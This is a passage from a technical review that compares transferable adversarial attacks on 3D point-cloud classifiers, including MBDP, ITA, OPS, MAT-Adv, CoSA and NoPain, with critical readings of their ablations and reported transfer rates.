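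Their starting observation also raises doubt about whether requiring altered copies to fool the surrogate improves transfer. They randomly split perturbations that GeoA3 had made on PointNet, and about 84% of the parts still fooled PointNet. But GeoA3 transfers poorly, so a perturbation can depend heavily on the surrogate even when its parts still fool that model.

### Spectral-aware admix and MBDP

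Both later attacks have much higher reported averages than these three. The first, from *Improving the Transferability of 3D Point Cloud Attack via Spectral-aware Admix* (Hu, Liu and Hu, 2024), works with frequencies, as AOF does. It adapts Admix, an image attack that blends a little of an image from another class into the input before computing the gradient. Two point clouds cannot be blended this way, because the tenth point in one does not correspond to the tenth point in the other. The new attack therefore mixes their graph Fourier coefficients, which at least have an order, from low frequency to high.

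The mixture keeps 90% of the attacked cloud's first 32 coefficients, which describe its broad shape, and 25% of the rest. The attack averages gradients over 20 mixtures for each of nine other clouds. It chooses those clouds by first running a few steps with many candidates and keeping the ones whose gradients are closest in direction to the gradient of the unmixed adversarial cloud.

However, each cloud has its own graph and so its own set of patterns. The eighth coefficient may correspond to quite different changes in shape for a chair and a lamp, and the sign of each pattern is arbitrary. The mixtures may therefore behave more like structured noise than blends of two objects.

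On the same four networks used to test AOF, Hu and colleagues' attack has an average transfer rate of 66.3% with the selection step and 51.1% without it, compared with 23.0% for AdvPC. It fools PointNet 51% to 62% of the time, far more often than any of the three older attacks. Hu and colleagues did not compare it with AOF or PF-Attack, or test it without the mixing, so only the 15-point gain from selecting the clouds has a clear cause.

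*Generating Transferable Traffic Object Adversarial 3D Point Clouds via Momentum-based Decompose Perturbation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MBDP, which builds on PF-Attack and, like FAGA, uses momentum. MBDP keeps a separate running total for each of the two parts and shrinks the old total by a tenth at each step. It then moves every coordinate by 0.01 according to the sign of that total, regardless of the gradient's size there.

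MBDP averages 54.7% on ModelNet40 at a budget of 0.18 and 58.3% at 0.45, which is 14.5 and 11.5 points above the averages in the PF-Attack paper. Most of the difference comes from DGCNN:

| Target, average over three surrogates, ε = 0.18 | AdvPC | PF-Attack | MBDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 14.9% | 17.5% | 29.9% |
| PointNet++ (both versions) | 40.1% | 60.2% | 68.2% |
| DGCNN | 28.3% | 22.9% | 52.6% |

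PF-Attack transfers better than MBDP from PointNet to the multi-scale PointNet++, succeeding 49.6% of the time compared with 30.8%. The MBDP paper uses PF-Attack's settings but leaves PF-Attack out of its results table. It also tests neither the splitting nor the momentum on its own.

The printed algorithm makes this gap more serious. It adds the two parts together and computes the gradient of the combined cloud's loss with respect to each. Both parts start at zero and receive the same gradient at every step, so they would stay identical, and the method would be an ordinary momentum attack with a doubled step. The loss function elsewhere in the paper includes the split versions, so the code may use them. Still, the improvement could come from momentum or the larger steps rather than from splitting.

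The same paper also tests MBDP on objects cut out of KITTI, a set of street scans from a car-mounted lidar. With six classes, including cars, cyclists and trams, the transfer rate averages 75.5%. The paper tests no other attack on these objects and does not give the networks' accuracy on unaltered clouds, so the high rate may come mostly from weak classifiers.

### Smoother changes, larger changes or less overfitting?

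The simplest explanation for these gains is that a second requirement forces the attack to move points further. Larger perturbations do transfer better. When Guo and colleagues raised the perturbation limit from 0.06 to 0.18, the average transfer rate of their own attack from PointNet to eight other networks rose from 56.6% to 96.1%.

Results from targeted attacks also support this. These attacks usually need larger changes than untargeted ones because they have to produce a particular label. When Liu and colleagues attacked DGCNN with 3D-Adv, PointNet++ mislabelled 13.6% of the clouds from the untargeted version and 55.6% from the targeted one. AOF's rate rose less, from 70.6% to 86.4%, so the gap between the two attacks shrank by almost half. PointNet++ gave hardly any of the targeted clouds the intended label (0.7% for 3D-Adv and 3.3% for AOF), so the targeted attacks probably succeeded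 by damaging the shapes enough to cause errors.

But the size of the displacements does not fully explain how well an attack transfers. Hamdi and colleagues ran AdvPC with and without the autoencoder and measured the combined length of all the displacements. Some runs set a hard limit on the change to each coordinate, and others penalized the combined length.

| Surrogate and constraint | Length without autoencoder | Length with | Transfer without | Transfer with |
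|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, limit | 0.55 | 0.72 | 9.2% | 13.1% |
| PointNet++ (MSG), limit | 1.84 | 1.45 | 18.5% | 25.8% |
| PointNet++ (SSG), limit | 0.83 | 0.70 | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| DGCNN, limit | 2.12 | 2.40 | 26.2% | 35.6% |
| PointNet++ (MSG), penalty | 0.96 | 0.98 | 13.4% | 16.6% |
| DGCNN, penalty | 1.53 | 1.58 | 23.2% | 29.9% |

On the multi-scale PointNet++ with a hard limit, the autoencoder raised transfer even though the points moved less in total. In the last two rows, the perturbation's length barely changed and transfer still rose by three to seven percentage points, so the autoencoder must also be improving the perturbation's direction. It did not help on the single-scale PointNet++, where transfer stayed close to the error rate on clean clouds.

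The comparison by Guo and colleagues covers all three older methods. They attacked 1,000 clouds on PointNet with a limit of 0.18 and recorded how much of that limit each attack used. The averages below are over the eight other networks.

| Attack | Budget used | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| HiT-ADV | 0.11 | 11.4% |
| KNN | 0.17 | 23.5% |
| AdvPC | 0.06 | 26.2% |
| GeoA3 | 0.08 | 32.3% |
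| AOF | 0.09 | 47.6% |
| PF-Attack | 0.16 | 49.0% |

KNN used almost the whole budget but transferred half as well as AOF, which used about half of it. PF-Attack's small lead over AOF, however, might disappear if both used the same budget. The budget is only the maximum distance a point may move, so two attacks with the same budget can still differ in total movement.

Hu and colleagues report that their attack transfers far better than AdvPC with less than half the displacement. This would be the strongest evidence against perturbation size as the explanation for better transfer, but their distance figures are hard to interpret. For AdvPC on DGCNN, they list an average distance (Chamfer) of 0.0844 and a maximum distance (Hausdorff) of 0.0148. An average cannot exceed the maximum on the same scale, so the columns use different definitions or contain errors.

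Smoothness does not explain transfer in general either. It fits AOF, which loses much of its advantage when it no longer favours low frequencies. But HiT-ADV bends whole regions smoothly and transfers worst of the six attacks in this comparison, so a smooth perturbation can still be too specific to the surrogate. PF-Attack transfers about as well as AOF, and splitting coordinates at random does not favour smooth changes, although the attack also uses a Chamfer penalty and moves points only along the surface normals.

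Less overfitting to the surrogate best explains the rest of the evidence. As the altered copy is given more weight, AdvPC and AOF both succeed slightly less often on the surrogate but usually transfer better, much as a regularised classifier loses some accuracy on its training data but does better on new data. This evidence is indirect because these papers measure transfer only to different architectures. A direct test would attack one PointNet and measure success on another trained from different starting weights. 3D-Adv had only a 5.5% success rate in that setting.

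The attack can also overfit the way the copy is altered. Hamdi and colleagues passed AdvPC's clouds through a newly trained autoencoder instead of the one used in the attack, and the clouds then fooled DGCNN only 17.2% of the time. The attack requires the clouds to succeed through the original autoencoder, so much of that success must depend on its particular weights. An attacker can avoid relying on one fixed alteration by changing it at every step, as PF-Attack does with its random splits.

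## Does randomly transforming the cloud during the attack help it transfer?

Other attacks rotate, stretch or jitter the cloud during the search, usually in a different way at each step, rather than splitting the perturbation at random as PF-Attack does. The idea comes from image attacks, where *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song et al., 2019) called it model augmentation, because applying a transformation T before the surrogate f gives a slightly different model, f′(P) = f(T(P)).

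### Why one surrogate can stand in for several

Lin and colleagues require the transformation to be loss-preserving, meaning that it barely changes the classifier's loss on clean inputs. If the transformation stopped the classifier from recognising a clean chair, the classifier would be a poor stand-in for a target model that can recognise it.

That condition is not enough. If f(T(P)) equals f(P) for every cloud, clean or altered, then attacking f′ is the same as attacking f. A useful transformation leaves the predictions mostly correct but changes the gradient.

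Averaging the gradients over many transformed copies can strengthen the part they share relative to the rest. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has a part of length 1 that other networks share and a perpendicular part of length 3 that is specific to the surrogate. The cosine between the whole gradient and the shared direction is 1/√10, or about 0.32. If the specific part pointed in an unrelated direction for each copy, averaging 26 copies would shrink it to about 3/√26 ≈ 0.59 and raise the cosine to 0.86.

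In practice, all the copies use the same weights, so averaging can't remove the surrogate-specific part they share. If that part has length 1, the cosine stays below 0.71 however many copies the attacker uses. Separately trained surrogates would presumably share less, but the attacker would have to train them.

The cosine matters because it largely determines transfer when the perturbation is small. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, consider an attack that moves a total distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. To a first approximation,

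increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · cos θ · ‖∇L_t‖

where θ is the angle between the two networks' gradients and ‖∇L_t‖ is the length of the target's. The last factor doesn't depend on the surrogate at all, which may be one reason why attacks transfer better in one direction than in the other.

### Learning the most harmful transformation

Liu and Hu (2021), in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, train a small network to find the transformation that does most to undo the attack. Their reasoning is that a perturbation which survives the toughest distortion should also survive the milder ones it meets in another classifier. The Imperceptible Transfer Attack (ITA) alternates between two steps:

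1. Adjust the displacements so that the surrogate gives a chosen wrong label to both the altered cloud and its transformed version.
2. Adjust the transformation so that the surrogate recognises the altered object again after transformation, while still recognising the transformed clean object.

A Chamfer penalty in the second step limits how much the transformation distorts the cloud. Liu and Hu run ten rounds, each with 500 updates of the displacements and 50 of the transformation. They then freeze the transformation and run a final 500-step attack on the surrogate, applying the transformation to the cloud before it enters the surrogate. The trained transformations look like combinations of shifts, rotations and shears.

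ITA moves points only along their surface normals, and by less than 0.02. That limit is a ninth of the smaller budget that most transfer papers use. The table shows ITA's transfer rates on ModelNet40 with different transformations applied to the cloud before it enters the surrogate.

| Transformation | PointNet to PointNet++ | PointNet to DGCNN | DGCNN to PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 4.4% | 18.7% |
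| Random, the same for the whole cloud | 31.3% | 20.0% | 36.9% |
| Random, different for each point | 38.4% | 26.8% | 42.6% |
| Learned | 54.6% | 42.2% | 67.1% |

Random transformations alone roughly double the first and third rates, and learning adds another 15 to 25 points. The random set for whole clouds included rotations of up to 180 degrees. These may be too strong to preserve the loss, so a gentler set might have done better.

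Liu and Hu argue that moving points along the normals also helps, because it preserves the geometry that all the networks rely on, but this restriction seems to contribute little. When they added the learned transformation to GeoA3, which moves points in any direction, its transfer rate from PointNet to DGCNN rose from 2.6% to 40.8%, close to ITA's 42.2%. The transformation also raised 3D-Adv's rate from 1.3% to 35.8%, even though the version they tested adds points near the object instead of moving existing ones.

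GeoA3 probably moved points further than ITA did, since it fooled PointNet itself every time in the transfer tests but only 88% of the time with a limit of 0.02. The rates also need careful interpretation because ITA targets a particular wrong label, while Liu and Hu define success as fooling the model. They presumably count any wrong label, since intended labels rarely carry over to another network.

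### Random scaling and shearing

The Scale and Shear (SS) attack does without the training. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving transferability of 3D adversarial attacks with scale and shear transformations*, add it to existing attacks by transforming the cloud at random steps, with probability 0.7 in most of their tests. Scaling multiplies the x, y and z coordinates by separate random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. Shearing adds small multiples of some coordinates to others:

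x′ = x + e·y + g·z
y′ = y
z′ = z + d·x + f·y

The four numbers d, e, f and g have random signs and sizes of up to 0.15. (The paper's printed matrix has a second f where g should be, presumably by mistake.) With d = 0.1, e = 0.1, f = −0.05 and g = 0.15, the point (0.5, 0.4, −0.2) moves to

(0.5 + 0.04 − 0.03, 0.4, −0.2 + 0.05 − 0.02) = (0.51, 0.4, −0.17)

The surrogate receives the sheared point, but the attack has to move the original one. Suppose the surrogate's loss rises by 1 for each unit of z′ and doesn't depend on x′ or y′. Since z′ contains 0.1·x and −0.05·y, the loss has slopes of 0.1, −0.05 and 1 in the original x, y and z. The shear has tilted the gradient slightly, but such tilts tend to cancel over many steps because their signs are random. The lasting difference is that the surrogate's gradients come from many slightly different shapes instead of one.

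Zhang and colleagues chose the ranges by testing four classifiers on 500 clean clouds and keeping the distortions that hardly affected accuracy or loss, as the loss-preserving condition requires. The next table shows some of their transfer rates with and without SS, counting only objects that the target classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | PointNet to PointNet++ | PointNet to DGCNN | DGCNN to PointNet++ |
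|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 5.3% → 10.7% | 3.8% → 7.7% | 5.8% → 27.3% |
| KNN | 11.0% → 26.3% | 10.2% → 21.7% | 30.6% → 46.9% |
| AdvPC | 30.4% → 35.7% | 14.6% → 16.5% | 60.1% → 65.8% |
| AOF | 56.8% → 58.6% | 28.7% → 30.0% | 61.7% → 68.2% |

SS improved transfer in all 48 combinations of attack, surrogate and target. The paper's headline claim of an improvement of over 3.6 times compared with the baseline seems to describe a single case, 3D-Adv from DGCNN to PointNet++, where the transfer rate rose by 21.5 points, about 3.7 times the original 5.84%. The gains are much smaller for attacks that already transfer well, and AOF gained no more than two points with PointNet as the surrogate. AOF and AdvPC already require a second version of the cloud to fool the surrogate, so random transformations may partly duplicate the effect of that requirement.

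Part of the gain may come from dropping a binary search rather than from the transformations. The ordinary versions of 3D-Adv, AdvPC and AOF use the search to adjust the weight of the distance term, which tends to keep the alteration small. Zhang and colleagues removed it when they added SS, and they observe that SS-3D-Adv disturbs the surface more than 3D-Adv does. The KNN results are better evidence that the transformations help, because the paper lists no binary search for that attack, and its transfer rate from PointNet still more than doubled on both targets in the table.

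### OPS: many transformations at every step

Guo and colleagues take the same idea further with Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimization (OPS), which combines many random transformations at each step instead of using one. The table sets out their analogy with training a classifier:

| Training a classifier | Making a transfer attack |
|---|---|
| Adjusts the network's weights | Adjusts the points' displacements |
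| Fits the training examples | Fits the surrogate |
| Should work on unseen examples | Should work on unseen models |
| Overfits if the examples are too few | Overfits if the surrogates are too few |
| Improves with altered copies of the examples | Improves with altered copies of the surrogate |

Lin and colleagues had already drawn this comparison in 2019. OPS adds a larger supply of altered surrogates, made in two ways.

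The first is to apply operators, which for point clouds are mainly rigid transformations such as rotations. OPS also chains up to four of them. Three basic operators would give 3 single operators, 9 chains of two, 27 of three and 81 of four. OPS first draws the same number from each length, three in this example, and then samples from those twelve, because sampling equally from all 120 would mostly select chains of four.

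The second is to add a random offset to every coordinate before applying the operator. The offsets come from ranges of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 times the budget ε, so at ε = 0.06 some coordinates shift by as much as 0.075. The offsets are used only to compute gradients and are not part of the final cloud.

Each step of the attack then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss for the current adversarial cloud.
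2. Draw Ne random offsets. For each, draw Np operators and compute the gradient for every resulting cloud.
3. Average all Np·Ne + 1 gradients.
4. Divide the average by the sum of its absolute values and add it to a running total, m, which carries over in full from step to step.
5. Move every coordinate by ε/T in the direction given by the sign of m, where T is now the number of steps, and keep the displacement within ε.

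Nearly all the computing time goes into the gradients, each of which needs one backward pass through the surrogate, for a total of T(Np·Ne + 1) passes. With the default of 10 steps, 5 operators and 5 offsets, this is 10 × 26 = 260 passes, not many more than the 200 that a plain 200-step attack needs. ITA updates its displacements and transformation about 6,000 times.

### Results from PointNet

Guo and colleagues ran OPS on PointNet using 3DTAB, a benchmark they built for the purpose. The clouds were the same 1,000 used for the older attacks, 25 from each of ModelNet40's 40 classes. In the table, PT-v1 and PT-v2 are two versions of Point Transformer, and RSCNN is a convolutional network based on the geometric relations between neighbouring points.

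| Target | AOF | PF-Attack | OPS, ε = 0.06 | OPS, ε = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointConv | 64.8% | 68.3% | 76.8% | 97.5% |
| PointCNN | 50.0% | 48.1% | 67.5% | 96.4% |
| PT-v2 | 60.9% | 57.6% | 67.3% | 97.5% |
| Point-PN | 59.8% | 61.8% | 60.6% | 97.3% |
| DGCNN | 41.9% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 97.1% |
| RSCNN | 35.3% | 41.1% | 47.2% | 95.2% |
| CurveNet | 39.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 96.3% |
| PT-v1 | 28.6% | 34.2% | 38.2% | 91.6% |

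At ε = 0.06, OPS has the highest success rate on every target except Point-PN, although AOF used 0.09 of its budget and PF-Attack 0.16. OPS fools PointNet itself 93.4% of the time, slightly less often than AOF does.

The largest single displacement is a poor measure of how much OPS changes a cloud. Because OPS uses only the sign of the running total, a coordinate with a small but steady gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, and both reach the limit after ten steps. If all 3,072 coordinates reached a limit of ε = 0.06, the L2 norm of the perturbation would be 0.06 × √3072 ≈ 3.3. AdvPC's average on PointNet was 0.72 in its own paper. OPS may therefore change the whole cloud much more than attacks with a similar maximum displacement.

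At ε = 0.18, eight quite different networks fail on 91.6% to 97.5% of the clouds, so the architecture hardly matters any more. Either the attack has found a weakness they all share, or it has damaged the shapes so badly that no classifier could be expected to recognise them. A control with random displacements of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one. Guo and colleagues present the results at 0.18 for reference only and base their claims on those at 0.06.

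More sampling usually helps. When attacks were transferred from PointNet to PT-v1, success rose with both the number of offsets and the number of operators, and the offsets helped more. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because rigid transformations produce surrogates that are too alike. Another possible reason is that a random offset can give a gradient to a point that would otherwise have none because of PointNet's max-pooling, so averaging over offsets should yield useful directions for more of the points.

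Extra sampling can help the image version of OPS transfer. When its attacks are made on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and tested on ViT, a transformer, they succeed 58.7% of the time with 260 backward passes, 71.2% with 1,010 and 76.3% with 9,010.

It is less clear how much of OPS's lead over the older point-cloud attacks comes from the sampling, because OPS also uses momentum and sign-based steps, and the results table has no attack that uses these without random transformations. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of image attacks, similarly warns that comparing transformation-based attacks with those that only improve the gradient is unfair. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) shows that the parts can be separated, since it keeps the sampling loop of OPS but replaces the sign-based step with one whose scale for each coordinate can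 only shrink.

### Are the targets really near the surrogate?

Guo and colleagues support the method with a theory about the space of all possible classifiers. They measure the distance between two classifiers h₁ and h₂ as

d(h₁, h₂) = | F(h₁) − F(h₂) |

where F is a classifier's average loss on clean data. An accurate surrogate and an accurate target both have a low average loss, so the distance between them is small. Transformed copies of the surrogate that still classify well are close to it too. Sampling these copies should therefore resemble sampling from a neighbourhood that contains the targets.

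This distance compares only two averages, so two classifiers that each mislabel 8% of objects could be at distance 0 even if they never made the same mistake. Two classifiers could also agree on every clean object and still respond differently to an attack. Suppose each object has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal on clean data. One classifier uses only x₁, the other uses only x₂, and both give the same output for every clean object. They are at distance 0, but their gradients are perpendicular. The approximation of Demontis and colleagues then implies that a small attack on the first classifier has no effect on the second.

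3D-Adv's failure to transfer between two PointNets shows the same gap in real networks, since the two should be very close by this measure.

The theory also doesn't distinguish useful transformations from useless ones. The surrogate is at distance 0 from itself, so 26 identical copies would meet the theory's condition perfectly, but attacking them would be the same as attacking the surrogate once. Guo and colleagues found that rigid transformations help less because they are too similar, which suggests that the theory is missing variation in the gradients. Low average loss is at best a reason to avoid transformations that make objects unrecognisable.

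*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) lists several other explanations from the image literature, including that transformations vary which parts of the image the surrogate attends to or disturb its internal features. The explanation that transformations average out gradient noise has the advantage of predicting that they should help little when the surrogate's gradient has little noise.

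In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) found a similar pattern with images. They ran the same attack with and without random resizing and padding, and averaged the results over four targets. The transformation raised transfer from 44.0% to 58.6% when the attack was made on an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the attack was made on an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network's gradient was much noisier. Its average cosine similarity with the gradients for slightly perturbed copies of the same image was 0.64, compared with 0.98 for the adversarially trained network.

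Their candidate explanation is that resizing shifts both networks' gradients away from the original direction, but only the noisy one gains enough from averaging to make up for it. The effect was much weaker on small images. Still, this explanation fits the results better than a theory based on average loss, which doesn't explain why the same transformation helps one accurate surrogate and harms another. The point-cloud attacks here all used ordinarily trained surrogates, so it is unknown whether random transformations would also reduce transfer from an adversarially trained PointNet.

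Point-PN is also hard to explain under the theory. It classifies clean objects well, so it should be in the same neighbourhood as the other targets, but OPS becomes less successful against it as the sampling increases. Guo and colleagues note that Point-PN has few trained parameters and a very different design from the other targets, and suggest that this design might inspire new defences.

The rest of their results suggest a less encouraging reason, which is that Point-PN may be sensitive to irregular disturbances that the other networks tolerate. Attacks that rarely transfer elsewhere work unusually well on Point-PN. HiT-ADV fools it 29.0% of the time but no other target more than 13.2%, and GeoA3 fools it 46.3% of the time but no other more than 36.7%. Averaging over more copies would remove some of these irregular disturbances from the perturbation, so the attack would work better on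 most networks but worse on Point-PN.

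## What is gained by changing a shape's encoding instead of its points?

Random transformations reduce an attack's dependence on the surrogate by varying the surrogate's input. Another group of attacks restricts the alterations instead. The attacker uses an autoencoder to turn a cloud P into a short code z = Enc(P), changes the code rather than the points, then decodes the result:

P′ = Dec(z + δ)

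AdvPC uses an autoencoder too, but it moves the points directly and rebuilds the cloud only to check that the attack survives.

One change to a shape's encoding moves many points together and might, for example, thicken all four legs of a chair. Tang and colleagues, who designed the CoSA attack, hypothesise that such changes alter structure that all classifiers rely on and give the attack less room to exploit one network's quirks.

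The earlier gradient example, with a shared part of length 1 and a surrogate-specific part of length 3, shows how changing the encoding could help. Suppose the code has 128 numbers, so the decoder can move the cloud in only 128 independent directions out of 3,072. If the specific part points in a random direction, it keeps about 128/3,072 of its squared length, so its length falls from 3 to 3 × √(1/24) ≈ 0.61. If the shared part keeps its full length, the cosine between the gradient and the shared direction rises from 0.32 to 0.85.

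Both assumptions could fail because an autoencoder is trained to rebuild shapes, not to find what classifiers have in common. Its code may keep directions that affect only the surrogate and drop detail that every classifier uses.

### Perturbing the whole code

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ShapeAdv*, used codes of 128 numbers and tried three ways of keeping the altered shape close to the original:

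- penalise the distance between the old and new codes;
- penalise the Chamfer distance between the original cloud and the decoded one;
- penalise the average Chamfer distance to the original and to the most similar training shapes of the same class, so that the result resembles a blend of several chairs, for example.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) notes that two point clouds can have similar encodings but very different shapes.

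ShapeAdv does not transfer especially well. In tests by Tang and colleagues on ModelNet40 with a budget of 0.18, its success rate averages 20.9% over the twelve surrogate-target pairings of PointNet, DGCNN, PCT and PointMamba. AdvPC averages 22.5% and AOF 29.7%, and neither perturbs a code. Like 3D-Adv's, ShapeAdv's misclassification term drops to zero as soon as the surrogate gives a wrong label, so the search may stop too close to the surrogate's decision boundary.

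Tang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Manifold Attack on Point Clouds via Parameter Plane Stretching*, use a flat sheet as the encoding. A network maps each position on the sheet to a position on the object's surface, and their attack, Mani-Adv, stretches the sheet until the resulting cloud fools the surrogate. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) reports that Mani-Adv disturbs curvature the most of the ten attacks compared on PointNet, although Tang, Wu and colleagues describe its clouds as smooth. The curvature change is 0.018 on ModelNet40, against 0.007 for the next highest attack, and 0.083 on ScanObjectNN, against 0.019.

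### MAT-Adv: describing a shape by spheres

MAT-Adv uses an encoding with a geometric meaning. The medial axis transform describes a solid shape as the union of the largest spheres that fit inside it, so a thin chair leg becomes a row of small spheres. Tang, Gao and colleagues train an autoencoder to approximate this description with 128 spheres. Each has a centre, a radius and a list of learned features that help the decoder restore detail. The attack repeats steps 2 to 4:

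1. The encoder picks a spread of points from the cloud and places each sphere's centre at a weighted average of them. It estimates the radii from the distances between these points and the centres.
2. The attack adds its current changes to the centres, radii and features.
3. The decoder places eight points on each sphere, 1,024 in all, and a small network adjusts their positions using the features of nearby spheres.
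4. The surrogate classifies the result. The attack updates its changes to make the correct label less likely, with penalties on the Chamfer distance and on the size of the changes.

If a sphere's radius grows from 0.10 to 0.12, its eight points all move outward by 0.02 before the network adjusts them. An attack that moves the points directly could push four out and four in.

At every step, MAT-Adv also drops the changes to a random half of the spheres. The remaining changes must fool the surrogate on their own, so the search cannot depend on a few spheres or one particular combination. PF-Attack's random splits serve a similar purpose.

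The table shows transfer rates on ShapeNet Part, a collection of computer-made shapes in 16 categories. Each rate is an average over the twelve source-target pairings of PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv, and includes only objects that the target classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | ε = 0.18 | ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| KNN | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| PF-Attack | 11.7% | 28.0% |
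| AOF | 12.9% | 17.8% |
| AdvPC | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| MAT-Adv | 21.6% | 47.3% |

MAT-Adv has the highest rate on ten of the twelve pairs at the smaller budget and on all twelve at the larger one. Its rate jumps between the two budgets partly because Tang, Gao and colleagues also cut both penalties to a tenth when they raise the budget, which would encourage larger changes even without the higher limit.

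The next table shows the effect of the random masking, with PointNet as the surrogate.

| Target | No masking, ε = 0.18 | Masking, ε = 0.18 | No masking, ε = 0.45 | Masking, ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 26.8% | 29.9% | 44.4% | 54.1% |
| DGCNN | 25.2% | 29.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| PointConv | 18.0% | 20.0% | 20.9% | 40.8% |

Masking adds two to four percentage points at the smaller budget and four to twenty at the larger one. Even without masking, MAT-Adv beats every older attack on these three targets, so the encoding accounts for at least part of its lead.

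It is less clear that MAT-Adv transfers well because of the spheres. In another ablation, it transferred well only when it changed the features, which are learned numbers with no geometric meaning, along with the centres and radii. If the spheres captured a weakness that all networks share, changing the centres and radii alone should have transferred well.

MAT-Adv's lead also disappears on ModelNet40. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, it averages 29.7% over the twelve pairs at a budget of 0.18, the same as AOF and slightly below PF-Attack's 30.8%. CFG, which perturbs points, averages 36.5%. Several researchers worked on both the MAT-Adv paper and this comparison, so they probably did not run MAT-Adv with poor settings.

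### CoSA: mixing class prototypes

CoSA starts from an ordinary learned code of 384 numbers and replaces it with a mixture of typical codes for the object's class.

Before any attack, Tang and colleagues encode the shapes of each class and sort the codes into five clusters. The cluster centres are the class's prototypes. For chairs, they might correspond to an armchair, a stool and so on. These five codes form the columns of a matrix D. To attack a cloud with code z, CoSA then proceeds as follows:

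1. Find weights α that make the mixture Dα close to z, by minimising ‖z − Dα‖² + 0.1·Σ|αᵢ|. The second term pushes unhelpful weights to zero, which makes the mixture sparse.
2. Move the prototypes to D + UΓ. The columns of U are three directions in code space, and Γ sets how far each prototype moves along each direction.
3. Mix the moved prototypes with the same weights, z′ = (D + UΓ)α, and decode z′.
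4. Adjust U and Γ to make the surrogate misclassify the decoded cloud, with a distance penalty and two smaller terms that keep Γ simple and the directions perpendicular. Repeat 2,000 times.
5. Clip the result so that no coordinate differs from the original by more than ε.

Clipping requires pairing each decoded point with an original one, and Tang and colleagues do not explain how they do this.

For example, the code z might be (0.6, 0.4, 0.3), with two prototypes, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If the sparsity term is small enough to ignore, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The mixture is then (0.6, 0.4, 0), which loses the 0.3 because both prototypes have 0 in the third position. If the attack moves the first prototype by 0.5 and the second by 0.25 along a single shared direction, (0, 1, 0), the mixture moves by 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4 in that direction, so the new code is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

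Adversarial examples that CoSA crafts on PointNet with a budget of 0.18 fool DGCNN 55.1% of the time, PCT 48.8% and PointMamba 62.7%. These rates are 12 to 18 percentage points higher than CFG's. Across all twelve pairs of source and target models, CoSA averages 51.0%, and CFG beats it only when examples transfer from PCT to PointMamba.

An ablation removed the prototypes, the shared directions or both, again with PointNet as the surrogate and a budget of 0.18.

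| Version | DGCNN | PCT | PointMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27.4% | 18.5% | 23.6% |
| Shared directions only | 32.2% | 23.8% | 25.2% |
| Prototypes only | 52.3% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Both | 55.1% | 48.8% | 62.7% |

The prototypes provide most of the gain. The version without the prototypes or the method's other addition does about as well as ShapeAdv, which confirms that perturbing a shape's encoding is not enough on its own to make an attack transfer.

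The shared directions probably add so little because restricting the change to three directions rules out no altered code. Since α stays fixed, the whole change to the code is the single vector UΓα. CoSA optimises U during the attack instead of fixing it in advance, so one of the three directions can point anywhere in code space. The restriction can only affect the path the search takes and, through the extra terms in the loss, the size of the change.

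U is not confined to mixtures of prototypes, so the final code can leave the space they span. The prototypes most clearly affect the starting point, because the search begins from the mixture Dα instead of the object's own code. Five prototypes cannot reproduce everything in the object's 384-number code, so the mixture describes a more generic chair. Starting there could steer the attack towards features that all networks use, as Tang and colleagues believe, or the generic shape could itself confuse the classifiers before the attack has changed anything.

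### NoPain: attacking without a classifier

*NoPain* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) searches for gaps between the encodings of real shapes. An encoding inside a gap should decode to a point cloud that no classifier was trained on, so the attack doesn't need a classifier to guide it.

To find the gaps, NoPain uses optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here the first distribution is random noise, and the second consists of the codes of N real shapes, each of which has to receive 1/N of the noise. With half the squared distance as the cost, the solution gives each code yᵢ a height hᵢ and sends a noise point x to the code with the largest value of

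yᵢ·x + hᵢ

An algorithm adjusts the heights until every code receives its share.

Suppose codes are single numbers and three shapes have the codes 0, 1 and 5. To divide standard normal noise equally among them, values below −0.43 must go to 0, values between −0.43 and 0.43 to 1, and the rest to 5. Heights of 0, 0.43 and −1.29 achieve this. As the noise value increases, the output jumps by 1 at the first boundary and by 4 at the second. Li and colleagues call a boundary with a large jump a singular boundary, and NoPain would place its altered code in the gap between 1 and 5.

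For each shape, the attack draws a noise point x that maps to the shape's code yᵢ and finds the eleven codes with the next-highest values. It picks a neighbour yₖ whose direction differs enough from that of yᵢ, then decodes the mixture

ŷ = λᵢyᵢ + λₖyₖ

Each code receives a region of the noise, and its weight is inversely proportional to the distance from x to the region's centre. Distances of 1 and 3 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The threshold for a large enough difference on ModelNet40 is 1.6. The printed formula gives a cosine, which cannot exceed 1, so the threshold is presumably an angle of 1.6 radians, or about 92 degrees.

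The table compares NoPain, run with two autoencoders, to attacks made on PointNet++. SI-Adv, the attack by Huang and colleagues, slides points along the surface.

| Target, ModelNet40 | AOF | SI-Adv | NoPain, PointFlow | NoPain, Point-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 13.7% | 54.5% | 97.7% | 100% |
| PointConv | 39.7% | 69.5% | 72.2% | 82.8% |
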